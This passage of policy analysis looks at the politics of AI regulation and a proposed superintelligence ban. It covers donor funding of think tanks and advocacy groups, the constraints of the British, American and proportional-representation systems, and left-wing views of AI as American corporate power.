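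Companies and donors can still pay for influence between elections. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle, has given or pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to the Tony Blair Institute, which urges governments to adopt AI quickly. In CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025), ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, complained that companies lobby against rules. Briefing 160 politicians costs far less than a primary campaign in Manhattan, but City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that his own group also depends on wealthy backers, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

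The political system affects what supporters of a ban can achieve. A British government with a majority controls most of the Commons timetable, so 70 lawmakers can do little unless they persuade the prime minister. If they did, he could probably pass a ban without opposition votes, whereas American supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate. Proportional representation, which Germany and New Zealand use, makes it easier for smaller parties to win seats with policies most voters rank low, but those parties don't necessarily take up superintelligence. New Zealand's Greens want to regulate AI, but their co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick dismissed "claims of existential destruction by tech billionaires", according to the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'*.

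Much of the left outside the United States also sees AI as a form of American power. In the Labour-left critique *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen argues that American technology companies may have captured British policy and wants Burnham to return to Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules. Resentment of American power can lead the left to support a treaty that restrains the companies, or a national programme that competes with them. The British Greens want both a global regulator and domestic infrastructure. The two are compatible if Britain builds modest systems for its hospitals and schools, but a programme that tried to match OpenAI would add another competitor to the race.
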